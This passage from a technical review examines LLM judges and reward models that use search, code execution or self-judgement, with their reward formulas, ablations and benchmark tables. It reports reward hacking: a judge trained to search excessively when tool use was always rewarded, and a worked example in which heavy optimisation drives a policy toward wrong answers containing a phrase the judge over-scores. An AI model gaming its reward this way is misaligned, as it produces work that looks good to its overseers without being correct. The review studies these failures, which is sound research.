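$R_{\text{verdict}}$ is 1 for a correct verdict and 0 for a wrong one. $R_{\text{tool}}$ is 1 if the model chose a suitable tool and 0 otherwise, and the weight $\lambda$ is 0.5. The total reward is therefore 1.5 for a correct verdict with a suitable tool, 1 for a correct verdict without one, and 0 for a wrong verdict regardless of tool choice.

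For each pair of answers, the model writes five judgments. The training algorithm, GRPO, subtracts the group's average reward from each judgment's reward and divides the result by the group's standard deviation. Suppose one judgment earns 1.5, another earns 1 and the other three earn 0. The average is 0.5 and the standard deviation is about 0.63, so GRPO reinforces the first judgment with a weight of 1.58 and the second with 0.79, and discourages the other three with a weight of −0.79 each.

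Hu and colleagues tried removing parts of this formula. When they rewarded only the verdict, the model stopped searching and guessed from the text, and its accuracy dropped. When they rewarded tool use even after a wrong verdict, it searched far too much, a case of reward hacking. The full formula avoids both problems, but it does not check whether the search contributed to the verdict, so a lucky guess after a useless query to a suitable database still earns 1.5.

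The training pairs needed no human labels. A language model read a document, wrote a question about it, and answered the question twice, once with the document and once without. Hu and colleagues labelled the answer written with the document as better. They made about 27,000 training pairs and 2,000 test pairs this way, with answers of around 600 tokens.

### The no-tool control

RM-R1 is a reasoning judge that is the same size as OpenReward but uses no tools. Hu and colleagues trained it further on OpenReward's 27,000 pairs so that they would not attribute gains from the training data to search.

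| Judge | Search | Trained on these pairs | Wikipedia | Science | Medicine | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | No | No | 70.0% | 48.2% | 44.0% | 54.1% |
| GPT-4o | Yes | No | 76.4% | 58.6% | 53.4% | 62.8% |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | No | No | 74.6% | 49.2% | 51.1% | 58.3% |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | Yes | No | 75.6% | 56.1% | 58.0% | 63.2% |
| RM-R1 7B | No | No | 55.4% | 54.8% | 52.3% | 54.2% |
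| RM-R1 7B | No | Yes | 66.0% | 73.0% | 65.0% | 68.0% |
| OpenReward 7B | Yes | Yes | 93.0% | 90.0% | 91.0% | 91.3% |

Training on the pairs raised RM-R1's score by about 14 points without any tools. OpenReward scored another 23 points higher, and most of that lead probably comes from search. The comparison is not exact, because RM-R1 had already been trained as a judge before it saw these pairs. Running the finished OpenReward with its search tools switched off would have been a cleaner test. The version that stopped searching is close to such a test, since it had the same starting model and data, but Hu and colleagues report only its training curve, not its test accuracy.

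A bigger concern is that Hu and colleagues made the test pairs in the same way as the training pairs. The answer labeled as better is always the one whose writer had seen a document, and the judge can search the kind of collection that the document came from. If the judge retrieves that document or a similar one, it can look for the answer that matches. Real answers do not usually differ this clearly in what their writers had read.

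The wording of some answers even shows whether they were written with the document. In one example that Hu and colleagues print, the answer written without it opens with a remark that the provided information does not discuss the topic. RM-R1 could have learned such cues from the same training pairs but reached only 68%, so these cues do not explain most of OpenReward's score. Oddly, GPT-4o without search chose the "worse" medical answer more than half the time. Either fluent answers written from memory misled it, or some of the labels are wrong.

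Results on other data suggest a smaller advantage. OpenReward scored 79.4% on PandaLM, a set of comparisons between answers to instructions, and 77.7% on RewardBench. RRM-7B, a reasoning judge without tools that trained on 420,000 examples, scored 77.7% and 78.5%. OpenReward roughly matched it with 27,000 examples, which is a good result, and Hu and colleagues found little overlap between their training data and RewardBench. But search cannot settle many of these comparisons, and OpenReward did not repeat its 23-point lead on either set.

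### Choosing training data with OpenReward

Hu and colleagues also used OpenReward to pick preferred answers from UltraFeedback, a large set of prompts with several answers each. It agreed with the dataset's labels 75.2% of the time, against 68.9% for RM-R1. They then trained two Qwen2.5 models on the preferences that each judge selected, using direct preference optimisation. The table shows accuracy for the 7B policy:

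| Preferences chosen by | TruthfulQA | MMLU-Pro | TriviaQA | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No further training | 39.0% | 48.6% | 50.2% | 45.9% |
| RM-R1 | 41.0% | 48.8% | 51.5% | 47.1% |
| OpenReward | 43.3% | 50.6% | 50.1% | 48.0% |

OpenReward's data raised the average by 2.1 points, about one point more than RM-R1's. The gain was largest on TruthfulQA, and there was none on TriviaQA. For the 3B policy, the average rose by 1.5 points with OpenReward and 0.4 with RM-R1. So a judge that is much better at recognising well-sourced answers produced slightly better policies. The comparison appears to use RM-R1 without the extra 27,000 pairs. If so, both OpenReward's training data and its tools could account for some of the difference.

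### The judge still writes the query and reads the result

Search gives a judge evidence from outside its own weights, but those weights still determine what it looks up and how it interprets the results. Hu and colleagues present one of OpenReward's judgments on UltraFeedback as a success, but it shows how little a search can contribute. The question was about foreign influences on Romanian culture. Before searching, the judge wrote that answer A was more detailed. The search returned some text about Slavic influences, which the judge called consistent with answer A, but it checked almost none of the claims in either answer. The judge then chose A for being more detailed.

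TALE failed differently on a question about when the Royal Liverpool Hospital opened before its redevelopment. The proposed answer was 2022. The judge's first search found the correct year, 1978, but its next query included 2022, and the results confirmed that a new building had opened that year. TALE then accepted 2022, even though its notes already contained the correct year.

Badshah and colleagues examined 100 cases in which TALE disagreed with the human verdict. Only eight of the first search queries were off topic, and 77 were good enough, so most of the failures must have come later, from insufficient or conflicting results or from how the judge interpreted them. In some cases the results were inconclusive and the judge relied on its own memory, as its prompt allowed, which brings back the errors that search is supposed to correct.

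OpenReward must also identify which parts of a 600-token answer need checking, whereas the evaluation agent's fact-checker tries to check every claim. Huang, He and colleagues (2026) found in *Long-form RewardBench* that how well reward models judge long answers varies with the answer's length and the error's position. Checking claims one at a time should reduce this variation, but it requires many more searches.

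A judge that reads carefully can still be no more accurate than the pages it finds. OpenReward's copy of Wikipedia dates from 2018, so it could not have corrected the answer about the 2023 perfect game. Live search solves that problem but brings in pages that copy or contradict one another. *Benchmarking and Training Reward Models for Cross-Source Evidence Grounding in Search Agents* (2026) points out that finding support for a claim does not establish that the sources are independent. If three websites repeated one mistaken press release, any of these judges would treat them as three confirmations unless it checked where they got the information.

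## Training a judge to run code: TIR-Judge

An interpreter can count the letters in a text correctly every time, unlike a search engine, which can return a mistaken page. But the judge still has to write a program that checks the right thing. In *Incentivizing Agentic Reasoning in LLM Judges via Tool-Integrated Reinforcement Learning*, Xu, Chen and colleagues (2025) used reinforcement learning to teach small Qwen3 models to write and run Python while they judge, and called the result TIR-Judge, for "tool-integrated reasoning". They also tested the starting model with and without code before this training, which helps separate the benefit of having a tool from the benefit of learning to use it.

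### Reasoning, code and output

The judge reads a prompt and one or more answers. It writes some reasoning and, if a calculation would help, a program. An interpreter runs the program and adds the output to the text, and the judge carries on from there. In symbols, step $k$ is

$$(r_k, c_k) \sim J(x \oplus s_{k-1}), \qquad o_k = I(c_k), \qquad s_k = s_{k-1} \oplus r_k \oplus c_k \oplus o_k$$

where $x$ is the prompt with its answers, $J$ is the judge, $r_k$ its reasoning, $c_k$ its code, $I$ the interpreter and $o_k$ the output. The sign $\oplus$ joins pieces of text, so $s_k$ is everything that the judge and the interpreter have written so far. The loop ends when the judge gives its verdict. It can score a single answer from 1 to 10, choose between two, or pick the best of a longer list.

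One test prompt asks for a letter to a friend who has moved away, in English, entirely in capitals, with at least 40 uses of the letter O. Letter A is all in capitals, but Letter B contains the lower-case word "remember" among some garbled text. TIR-Judge wrote a short program that counted the capital O's and compared each letter with an upper-case copy of itself. The program found 58 O's in A and 60 in B, but only A was all in capitals, so TIR-Judge chose A.

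Qwen3-8B, the model that Xu and colleagues started from, judged the same letters without code. It counted the O's phrase by phrase, finding one in "MY DEAREST FRIEND", which has none, and two in a sentence that has five. It added its counts for A to 23, although they sum to 26, and got 20 for B. It then concluded that both letters failed, but that B had more O's and was better.

Both letters pass the O test, so the count did not decide this case. Letter B loses because it contains lower-case words, which a judge could have noticed by reading. The program helped mainly by keeping the judge from getting confused by a count that it could not do.

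### The training items and the reward

The training set has 26,361 items: 8,036 in maths, 6,472 in coding, 3,590 in general reasoning, 3,263 on instructions that a program can check, 4,000 on helpfulness and 1,000 on safety. Some come from existing preference datasets. For others, Xu and colleagues sampled answers from open Qwen and Gemma models and used a program to mark each answer against a known solution or a stated constraint. None of the labels came from a closed model.

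Each judgment earns the reward

$$R = R_c \times \big(0.1 + 0.9 \cdot \mathbb{1}[R_t = 1 \text{ and } R_f = 1]\big)$$

$R_c$ is 1 for a correct verdict and 0 for a wrong one. $R_t$ is 1 if the judge runs at most three programs and none produces an error. $R_f$ is 1 if the verdict and the code are in the required format. The bracketed indicator is 1 when both conditions hold and 0 otherwise. A correct verdict therefore gets a reward of 1 if both conditions hold and 0.1 if not, and a wrong verdict gets a reward of 0.

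On safety and general helpfulness prompts, $R_f$ also requires the judge to use no code. Xu and colleagues want the judge to learn when a tool helps, but for these two kinds of prompt they made that decision themselves when they designed the reward.

The judge writes eight judgments per item, and the training algorithm, DAPO, turns their rewards into weights as GRPO did for OpenReward. Suppose three judgments earn 1, one reaches the right verdict but earns 0.1 because its program crashed, and four reach the wrong verdict and earn 0. The average reward is 0.39 and the standard deviation is 0.48. DAPO reinforces the first three judgments with a weight of 1.29 and discourages the four wrong ones with a weight of −0.81. The judgment whose program crashed gets −0.60, so DAPO discourages it about three-quarters as strongly as a wrong one, even though its verdict was right. If all eight verdicts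 are right, or all eight are wrong, DAPO skips the item.

The reward formula gives no bonus for running code. OpenReward needed a bonus for searching because its model stopped searching without one. TIR-Judge can earn the full reward on a maths item without writing a program, so the reward encourages it to write programs only if they lead to more correct verdicts.

In the 2026 conference version of the paper, Xu and colleagues also tried adding the three parts of the reward instead of multiplying them. With a sum, the judge can earn reward for tidy output and working code even when its verdict is wrong. Adding the parts lowered the 4-billion-parameter judge's pairwise accuracy on PPE Correctness from 76.3% to 71.6%. They call this slightly worse, but the drop is nearly a third of the improvement from training.

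Themis was trained partly to predict what its tools would return, but Xu and colleagues left the interpreter's output out of TIR-Judge's training loss so that the model would not memorise it.

### Learning without a teacher

Small models write poor checking programs at first, and one remedy is to train them to imitate a stronger model. For the version called TIR-Judge-Distill, Xu and colleagues had Gemini 2.5 Flash judge training items with code execution. They kept about 10,000 of its correct judgments, trained the small model to reproduce them, and then applied reinforcement learning.

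TIR-Judge-Zero has no teacher. Its training goes in a cycle:

1. Reinforcement learning trains the starting model directly on the items.
2. The resulting judge writes four judgments for each item. Only those with a correct verdict, the right format and error-free code survive.
3. For each item, Xu and colleagues keep the surviving judgment with the fewest programs, or the shortest one if there is a tie.
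4. They train a fresh copy of the starting model on these judgments, apply reinforcement learning again, and return to step 2.

After two such rounds, the Zero version scored higher than the distilled one on PPE Correctness, 75.7% to 73.0% at 8 billion parameters and 76.3% to 71.3% at 4 billion. On IFBench, which tests how well a judge tells whether answers follow instructions, the distilled version scored higher at both sizes. Training the 8B Zero judge took 29 hours on eight H100 GPUs and cost about \$690, roughly twice as much as the distilled one. Xu and colleagues saw modest gains when they fine-tuned on the selected judgments without reinforcement learning.

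Training without a teacher still relied on outside supervision, because rewards for verdicts were based on known solutions, checking programs and human labels. The method therefore shows that a model can learn to use a tool for judging without a teacher, but not that it can find out on its own which answers are right.

### Giving an untrained judge a code tool

The table shows pairwise accuracy on the five parts of PPE Correctness, their average, and IFBench. RRM-32B is a reasoning judge that uses no tools.

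| Judge | General knowledge | Maths | Science | Coding | Instructions | PPE average | IFBench |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B, no code | 73.8% | 80.2% | 57.3% | 57.8% | 58.4% | 65.5% | 61.3% |
| Qwen3-8B with code, untrained | 72.0% | 85.2% | 56.0% | 54.3% | 60.8% | 65.7% | 52.5% |
| TIR-Judge-Zero 8B | 76.6% | 94.0% | 58.5% | 68.8% | 80.8% | 75.7% | 68.9% |
| RRM-32B, no code | 80.5% | 94.3% | 68.4% | 72.8% | 60.2% | 75.3% | 60.8% |

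Being able to run code changed the untrained model's PPE average by only 0.2 points. Its maths score rose by five points, but it got worse at judging code, where running a program ought to help most. Its IFBench score fell by almost nine points.

That IFBench loss may be smaller than it looks. Xu and colleagues showed each pair in one order, and when they reversed it, the untrained judge with code scored 57.4%. They did not report the reversed order for the judge without code. But the drop was much larger, from 55.9% to 27.1%, when the judge scored answers one at a time, which removes any effect of order. Equal scores earn half credit in that test, so a judge that gave every answer the same score would get 50%. Syntax errors, at about 5%, and format errors, at about 1%, are too rare to explain a result so far below 50%.

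Stronger models can do more with an unfamiliar tool. With no training as a judge, Gemini 2.5 Flash rose from 74.8% to 78.0% on PPE Correctness when it could run code, beating TIR-Judge. But it fell from 93.4% to 90.1% on RewardBench. Xu and colleagues attribute such losses to a limit on tool calls, because the model sometimes kept calling the interpreter until it hit the limit and never reached a verdict. In *Rubrics from the Task, Verdicts from Evidence* (2026), which uses TIR-Judge as its example of a tool-using judge, a judge that has run all the programs it is allowed must finish the verdict from the answer itself and state which result is missing.

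Training raised the 8B model's PPE average by ten points over the untrained version that could also run code. The gains were largest on instructions (20 points), coding (14.5) and maths (about nine). Accuracy rose by only 2.5 points on science questions, which need knowledge that a short program cannot supply. Syntax errors fell from 4.95% to 1.20%, which could account for less than four points even if every error had caused a wrong verdict. Most of the improvement must therefore come from changes in what the judge checked and how it used the results.

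### The same training without code

Comparing the trained and untrained models cannot show how much of the ten points depends on running code, because training can improve a judge even without a tool and some of the training items resemble the test. Both the training and test data include competition maths, instructions with checkable constraints, and answers from Gemma 2 9B, although Xu and colleagues removed prompts that overlapped with the benchmarks.

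Xu and colleagues therefore repeated the first round of reinforcement learning on the same data with code execution switched off. The judge with code was more accurate on reasoning and on instructions, while the text-only judge was slightly more accurate on the chat and safety parts of RM-Bench. This comparison, which the Themis and OpenReward experiments lacked, supports the claim that the tool itself contributes to the gain. But Xu and colleagues show the results in a chart without exact figures, so it is hard to say precisely how much of the gain comes from the tool and how much from the training.

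The small loss on chat and safety fits the evaluation agent's results, where tools also helped little with such answers. The finished 8B TIR-Judge still scored higher on RM-Bench than its starting model, Qwen3-8B, did without code. It scored 80.1% on chat and 93.9% on safety, compared with 78.6% and 88.6% for Qwen3-8B.

Mixing chat and reasoning data in training also mattered. Judges trained on only one of these did poorly on other kinds of questions. Xu and colleagues suggest that neither alone gave the model enough practice with tools.

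### Programs that check the wrong thing

The conference version also includes a judgment that went wrong. The prompt asked for exactly 150 words in a numbered list, with each item starting with a capital letter and ending with a full stop. The answer had seven numbered items, each starting with a bold title. TIR-Judge wrote a pattern to find a number followed by a capital letter, but the asterisks that mark bold text came between them, so the program found no list items. The judge relied on this result and gave the answer the lowest score, 1 out of 10.

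A reader can see seven items at a glance, and Xu and colleagues point out that counting them directly would have been simpler and more reliable than writing code. The program also counted 147 words, so the answer did break one of the rules, but that total includes the seven list numbers because the program split the text at spaces.

In another case, a prompt put a required keyword in curly brackets, and the judge's code searched for the brackets as well. Both times the interpreter ran the code correctly, and the mistake was in what the judge had written. CRITIC and T1 had the same trouble with maths programs that calculated correctly from a misread problem. Training on the verdict reduces such errors only to the extent that the training items expose them.

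The order and length of the answers had little effect on TIR-Judge's average accuracy. Reversing each pair changed the 8B Zero judge's PPE average from 75.7% to 75.4%. The largest change on a whole benchmark was 2.5 points, on RM-Bench, where the untrained model with code changed by 6.1 points. Individual verdicts may have changed more, since flips in opposite directions cancel out in the average. The judge was about equally accurate when the better answer was the longer one (77.7%) and when it was the shorter one (78.0%).

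### Compared with scalar reward models

Xu and colleagues compare TIR-Judge with three scalar reward models, using published scores.

| Model | PPE Correctness | RewardBench |
|---|---|---|
| ArmoRM 8B | 61.2% | 90.3% |
| Skywork-Reward-Gemma-2 27B | 54.7% | 93.8% |
| DeepSeek-BTRM 27B | 66.7% | 81.7% |
| TIR-Judge-Zero 8B, one answer at a time | 70.3% | 81.4% |
| TIR-Judge-Zero 8B, pairwise | 75.7% | 89.1% |

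A scalar model scores each answer without seeing the other, so TIR-Judge's 70.3% on PPE Correctness is the fairer figure to compare with the scalar models' scores. It is still higher than all three. Skywork's model scores close to chance on PPE Correctness but has the highest RewardBench score in the table.

How the two benchmarks were built helps explain this reversal. A judge can pick the better answer in many RewardBench pairs by recognising a strong writer's style or a proper refusal, but this helps little on PPE Correctness. Frick and colleagues also discarded most questions that the answering model got right more than 90% or less than 10% of the time, which removed many easy cases and lucky guesses.

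*Skywork-Reward-V2* (Liu, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) gives another reason to distrust high RewardBench scores. In tests of 31 leading open reward models, a rise from about 80% to over 90% on RewardBench did not reliably come with better results on newer benchmarks. Of the top 20 models on RewardBench, 16 shared a base model or had very similar training data.

Liu and colleagues' models make TIR-Judge's lead look much smaller. One, a scalar reward model built from Qwen3-8B, the model TIR-Judge also starts from, scores 75.1% on PPE Correctness and 93.7% on RewardBench without running code or writing out its reasoning. The version built from Llama 3.1 8B scores 83.4% on PPE Correctness. Xu and colleagues include neither model in their comparison, although Liu and colleagues published first.

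So scalar models can score above 67%, but the newer ones needed far more data, about 26 million preference pairs compared with TIR-Judge's 26,000 items. This evidence suggests that learning to run code is a very data-efficient way to reach about 75%, though a plain scalar model can match or exceed that score with enough well-chosen preference data.

Tools also contributed to that preference data. Liu and colleagues required their human annotators to use a search engine when checking facts and to have a language model run code when checking programs. In one experiment, adding pairs that people had labelled from the text alone raised the reward model's average benchmark score from 71.0 to 71.4. The score reached 72.1 when the annotators also had notes on what each request called for, and 74.2 when they followed the full procedure, including the tools. A scalar model can therefore benefit from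 outside evidence that it never receives as input, because the evidence made its training labels more accurate.

### Compared with larger text-only judges

RRM-32B has four times as many parameters as TIR-Judge and reaches almost the same PPE average by reasoning in text alone. RM-R1's 32B version scores 75.6%. TIR-Judge leads RRM-32B by about 20 points on the instruction items but trails it on general knowledge, science and coding. Without the instruction items, RRM-32B would average 79.0% and TIR-Judge 74.5%.

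The larger judge also does better on CodeJudgeBench, a set of programming comparisons, scoring 76.3% to 69.3%. Even with an interpreter, a judge has to come up with inputs that expose the bug. A larger model may be better at that, or may find the bug by reading the code. Text-only judges have evidently become much better at reading code since the evaluation agent experiments, where they did worse than guessing.

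TIR-Judge beats three trained, text-only 7B judges by about nine to eleven points on PPE Correctness. This comparison is less useful than it first appears, because TIR-Judge's base model, Qwen3-8B, scored 65.5% before any training, about the same as the 65.4% that RRM-7B scored after training on 420,000 items.

### Choosing among sampled answers

To test best-of-N selection, Xu and colleagues sampled 16 answers per problem and had TIR-Judge-Zero and RRM-7B each choose one from the same set. In the pairwise format, each judge compared the answers in a knockout tournament. The 8B TIR-Judge-Zero's selections were more accurate than RRM-7B's by 6.7 points on the AIME 2024 mathematics competition, 5.0 on AIME 2025, 3.9 on BigCodeBench (a set of 1,139 programming tasks) and 4.7 on IFEval (a test of instruction following).

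The AIME gain is an average over four policies, whose individual gains vary greatly. The table gives the number of problems solved out of the 60 from both years combined.

| Policy | Single answer | Majority vote | RRM-7B chooses | TIR-Judge-Zero 8B chooses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 27B | 11 | 17 | 19 | 25 |
| Qwen2.5 32B | 6 | 8 | 19 | 27 |
| Qwen3 32B, thinking | 46 | 50 | 49 | 49 |
| DeepSeek-R1-0528-Qwen3-8B | 44 | 46 | 47 | 47 |

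TIR-Judge's whole advantage over RRM-7B comes from the two weaker policies. With Qwen2.5 32B, TIR-Judge found right answers that a majority vote almost always missed. With the two strong policies, the judges tied, and neither did clearly better than a vote. Song and colleagues also found, without tools, that filtering helped less as the generator became more capable. Sixty problems are too few to rule out a small benefit for strong policies. But today's policies are far stronger than any of these, so the average gain is a poor estimate of what the method would add now.

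The judging format also made a large difference. When the 8B judge scored each answer separately, it selected 125 right answers across the four policies, compared with 148 in the tournament. RRM-7B selected 134. Scoring from 1 to 10 produces many ties, which Xu and colleagues broke by majority vote. On BigCodeBench, the 8B judge still beat RRM-7B by about two points when it scored answers separately.

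### When the judge and the policy share a base model

Judging the last policy in the table is the closest this work comes to self-evaluation. According to *deepseek r1 0528 qwen3 8b* (2025), a model page from the software maker LM Studio, DeepSeek built this policy by training Qwen3-8B-Base on reasoning written by the much larger R1-0528. TIR-Judge's starting model, Qwen3-8B, is from the same family and is the same size. The judge and the policy therefore appear to share their pretraining, along with the knowledge and gaps it left them, but they learned from different material how to answer questions.

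For this policy, the 8B judge raised the number of solved problems from 44 to 47, while the 4B judge reached 48 and RRM-7B reached 47. The shared base had no visible benefit or harm. The 8B judge's lack of a lead over RRM-7B can't be attributed to shared errors, because it also had no lead with Qwen3 32B, and the two policies share both high accuracy and Qwen3 origins, either of which could explain the result. A fairer test would use policies of equal strength, some built from the judge's base and some from another.

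A second overlap in the training data is that Qwen3-8B was among the models that wrote the sampled answers. The 8B judge therefore learned partly by judging its own starting model's answers, while a program checked its verdicts. Xu and colleagues do not report its accuracy on those answers separately. None of the answers in PPE Correctness comes from a Qwen model, so the main results do not measure self-evaluation. Measuring it would require TIR-Judge to answer the questions itself and then judge its own answers with and without code.

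## Using a model's own judgement as its training reward

TIR-Judge chose among answers that other models had already written, so a wrong verdict could affect only that choice. When a judge supplies the training reward, its mistakes can also affect the answers the policy writes later.

### Why an accurate judge can fail in training

Reinforcement learning usually limits how far the policy can drift from its starting point. A common objective is the average reward minus $\beta$ times the KL divergence, a measure of how far the policy's probabilities have moved from the original ones. The policy that maximises this objective gives answer $y$ the probability

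$$\pi^*(y \mid x) \propto \pi_0(y \mid x)\, \exp\big(r(x,y)/\beta\big)$$

where $\pi_0$ is the starting policy and $r$ is the judge's score. Training therefore multiplies each answer's original probability by an amount that grows exponentially with its score, and a smaller $\beta$ means heavier optimisation.

Suppose half of a policy's answers to a question are right, and the judge gives all of these a score of 1. It gives 0 to nearly all the wrong ones, but 2% of the wrong answers contain a phrase that earns them 1.5. On pairs of right and wrong answers from this policy, the judge has a pairwise accuracy of 98%. The formula gives these results:

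| Strength of optimisation | Right answers | Wrong answers with the phrase |
|---|---|---|
| Before training | 50% | 1% |
| $\beta = 0.5$ | 84% | 5% |
| $\beta = 0.1$ | 25% | 75% |
| $\beta = 0.05$ | 0.2% | 99.8% |

Light optimisation against this judge improves the policy, but heavy optimisation ruins it. Real training runs stop short of the exact optimum, and a policy can't exploit a phrase it never samples. Still, the example shows why a score on fixed pairs is not enough to assess a judge used as a reward. The score measures how often the judge is wrong, while training pushes the policy towards the errors that give the highest reward.

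When the policy judges itself, self-preference matters less than it does on a leaderboard, because every answer in the batch is the policy's own and subtracting the batch average removes any bonus they all share. Whether the judge stays frozen matters more. A frozen copy of the policy has the same blind spots throughout training. If the policy judges with its current weights, each update also changes the judge, and scores may rise for that reason alone.

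### The self-rewarding loop

Yuan and colleagues used the current policy as the judge in *Self-Rewarding Language Models* (2024). Their loop works as follows:

1. Developers fine-tune a model on good answers to instructions and on examples of judging.
2. The model writes several answers to each new prompt.
3. The same model scores them, following a judging prompt.
4. The highest-scoring and lowest-scoring answers form a preference pair, and direct preference optimisation trains the model on these pairs.
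5. The updated model goes back to step 2 as both writer and judge.

Wang, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Temporal Self-Rewarding Language Models*, repeated this loop with Llama 3.1 8B and had GPT-4o mini score the chosen and rejected answers. Over four rounds, the difference between their scores shrank ninefold. Part of that is what success looks like, because the policy's worst answers should improve. But it also removes what the next round learns from, as the gradient of the training loss shows:

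$$\nabla_\theta L = -\beta\,\big(1 - \sigma(\hat r)\big)\,\big(\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y_w \mid x) - \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y_l \mid x)\big)$$

Here $y_w$ is the chosen answer, $y_l$ is the rejected one, and $\hat r$ measures how much more the policy favours the chosen answer than a reference model does. The last bracket is the difference between the weight changes that would make each answer more likely. If the model represents the two answers almost identically, those changes nearly cancel. A self-judge is also more likely to mislabel a pair when the answers are almost equally good.

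Wang and colleagues kept the chosen and rejected answers in each pair apart by taking them from different versions of the model. They took the rejected answer from the original model if its worst attempt scored lower than the current model's worst. They then trained a temporary copy on these pairs and used the copy's best answer as the chosen one if the current model scored it higher than the current model's own best. Llama 3.1 8B won 29.4% of comparisons on AlpacaEval 2.0 after two rounds of this method, against 19.7% after four rounds of the ordinary loop. The number of rounds differed to keep the amount of computation similar.

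That is a large gain, but it does not show that the model's judgement was accurate, because a wider gap also helps a judge that often makes mistakes on close pairs. The judging skill also came partly from outside the model, which was trained to judge on 1,871 examples where GPT-4o's ranking matched human ratings. These examples included written explanations.

### A 1.5-billion-parameter model as its own judge

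A stronger judge should in principle give a better reward. *Grad2Reward* (Zhang, Lu and colleagues, 2026) tested this by training the same small policy, Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct, with judges of different sizes. The self-judge was a copy of the policy, frozen before training.

The questions were medical and scientific, and each came with a rubric, a list of weighted criteria for a good answer. The judge reads the question, the answer and one criterion, then returns "True" or "False". The reward is the total weight of the criteria the answer meets, divided by the total positive weight.

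Standard GRPO gives every token in an answer the same credit. Grad2Reward estimates how much each token contributed to the verdict:

$$b_t = e_t^\top\, \nabla_{e_t} \log p_{\text{judge}}(z \mid x, y, c)$$

In this formula, $e_t$ is the vector that represents token $t$ inside the judge, $z$ is the verdict and $c$ is the criterion. A softmax turns these values into shares that add up to 1, and each token gets its share of the reward. If an answer earns a reward of 0.6 for telling a patient to see a doctor, and the tokens in the sentence with that advice have shares totalling 0.8, the sentence receives 0.48. The calculation needs one backward pass through the judge and no extra training.

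The table gives the policy's rubric scores on test questions, as graded by Qwen3-30B-A3B.

| Judge during training | HealthBench | RaR-Medicine | ResearchQA | RaR-Science | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (untrained policy) | 32.2 | 27.7 | 41.2 | 36.2 | 34.3 |
| Qwen2.5 1.5B (self-judging) | 44.5 | 35.5 | 55.0 | 43.3 | 44.6 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 45.3 | 36.6 | 55.6 | 43.1 | 45.2 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 43.7 | 34.5 | 56.8 | 43.6 | 44.7 |
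| Qwen3 30B | 45.9 | 36.3 | 55.4 | 43.5 | 45.3 |

Self-judging produced about 94% of the improvement that the 30B judge did, even though the 30B judge came from the same family as the test grader. This is strong support for self-evaluation on this task, but a subject expert or a stronger model had already done the hardest part of the judging by specifying in the rubric what a good answer must contain. The judge only had to check whether the text contained it, which a 1.5B model can often do without medical knowledge.

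Standard GRPO, which gives one reward for the whole answer, averaged 41.7 on the same four datasets, so about three of the ten points gained came from Grad2Reward spreading the reward across tokens.

The evidence that the policy became more factual is weak. After training on RaR-Science, it scored 26.1% on GPQA-Diamond, a hard science test with four options per question, compared with 24.7% after standard GRPO. Zhang and colleagues interpret this as better factual accuracy, but both scores are close to the 25% expected from guessing.

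The experiment shows that a larger judge adds little when a good rubric is available. It didn't test what outside evidence would add, because none of the judges had a search engine or other tools.

### Direct verdicts and evidence tests

Some questions come with no rubric. "Nice job" can be praise or sarcasm, and a general criterion such as whether the speaker smiled fits both. Ong, Ryan and colleagues (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning with Comparative Evidence for Social Intelligence*, had a frozen copy of the policy write its own checks for such cases. Their method, RLCE, takes these steps for each question:

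1. The policy, which starts as Qwen3.5-9B, samples a group of answers, and RLCE merges those that mean the same thing.
2. For every pair of different answers, the frozen copy writes tests that would support one over the other, such as whether the speaker's tone contradicts the positive words.
3. The frozen copy checks each test against the video or text in the question. It can abstain if the material does not settle the matter.
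4. Each answer's score is the share of its supporting tests that pass minus the share of its opposing tests that pass.
5. Samples that gave the highest-scoring answer get a reward of 1 and the others get 0.

If three of the four tests for sarcasm pass and one of the four tests for praise passes, sarcasm scores 0.75 − 0.25 = 0.5 and praise scores −0.5. An answer's score doesn't depend on how many samples gave that answer.

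The baseline is direct self-judgement, in which the same frozen model judges the candidate answers. The table shows test scores averaged over three training runs.

| Training reward | IntentQA (intentions) | MOSEI (sentiment) | UR-FUNNY (humour) | PrefEval (user preferences) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (untrained policy) | 55.3 | 64.9 | 63.1 | 44.7 |
| Direct self-judgement | 57.3 | 67.4 | 60.4 | 46.7 |
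| Evidence tests (RLCE) | 58.5 | 70.9 | 69.5 | 75.4 |

Training on direct self-judgement raised scores by about two points on three tasks and lowered them by almost three on humour. Evidence tests did better on every task, although the difference on IntentQA was within the variation between runs. Both rewards came from the same model weights, so how a developer asks for a judgement can matter more than which model gives it. But RLCE uses many more model calls per question, which may explain some of its advantage.

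The 31-point gain on PrefEval has a more specific explanation. The user has often stated the preference earlier in the conversation, so a test can make the judge look for a particular sentence in the prompt. Tests for sentiment and humour have no such definite evidence to look for. RLCE uses no outside tools, so if the model misjudges the tone, every test that depends on it will be wrong.

Individual tests were unreliable. Verdicts on MOSEI were right 54% of the time with one test per question and 69% with twelve. The policy improved even though about three in ten verdicts were wrong. When direct self-judgement had preferred a wrong answer to a right one, RLCE reversed the order in 50% of cases on MOSEI and 43% on UR-FUNNY. These figures don't count cases where the tests overturned a correct verdict.

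Ong and colleagues also tried writing the tests once and keeping them for the whole run. The policy scored 46.6 on PrefEval with these fixed tests, compared with 77.8 when the frozen model wrote new tests for the policy's latest answers. On MOSEI, where the possible answers never change, the difference was about two points. So a frozen model can keep judging a policy as it changes, but it needs to write new tests as the policy's answers change.

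### Ranking attempts that a program has already marked

Outside evidence is easier to get in software work because a program can run an agent's patch against tests. But tests only return pass or fail, so when all eight attempts at a task fail, none scores above the average and the policy learns nothing from them.

Wu, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Binary Verifiable Rewards*, used the policy's own judgement to fill this gap, in a method called behavioural self-rewarding. The tests still decide which attempts pass. The current policy then compares pairs of failed attempts at the same task and says which made more useful progress, and whether its preference is slight, clear or strong. A Bradley–Terry model, the same one that underlies scalar reward models, converts these comparisons into scores for the task. The final reward is

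$$R_i = y_i + r_i, \qquad |r_i| \le 0.15 \text{ if } y_i = 0, \qquad r_i = 0 \text{ if } y_i = 1$$

where $y_i$ is 1 if attempt $i$ passes the tests and 0 if it fails. No failed attempt can score above 0.15, so however badly the policy judges, it can't make a failure worth more than a pass.

The training algorithm weights each attempt by its reward minus the average reward of the other seven. If one attempt passes and the other seven fail and get no self-reward, the pass gets a weight of 1. If all eight fail, the attempt the policy ranks highest gets a weight of at most 0.17, so self-judgement has at most about a sixth of the influence of a single pass.

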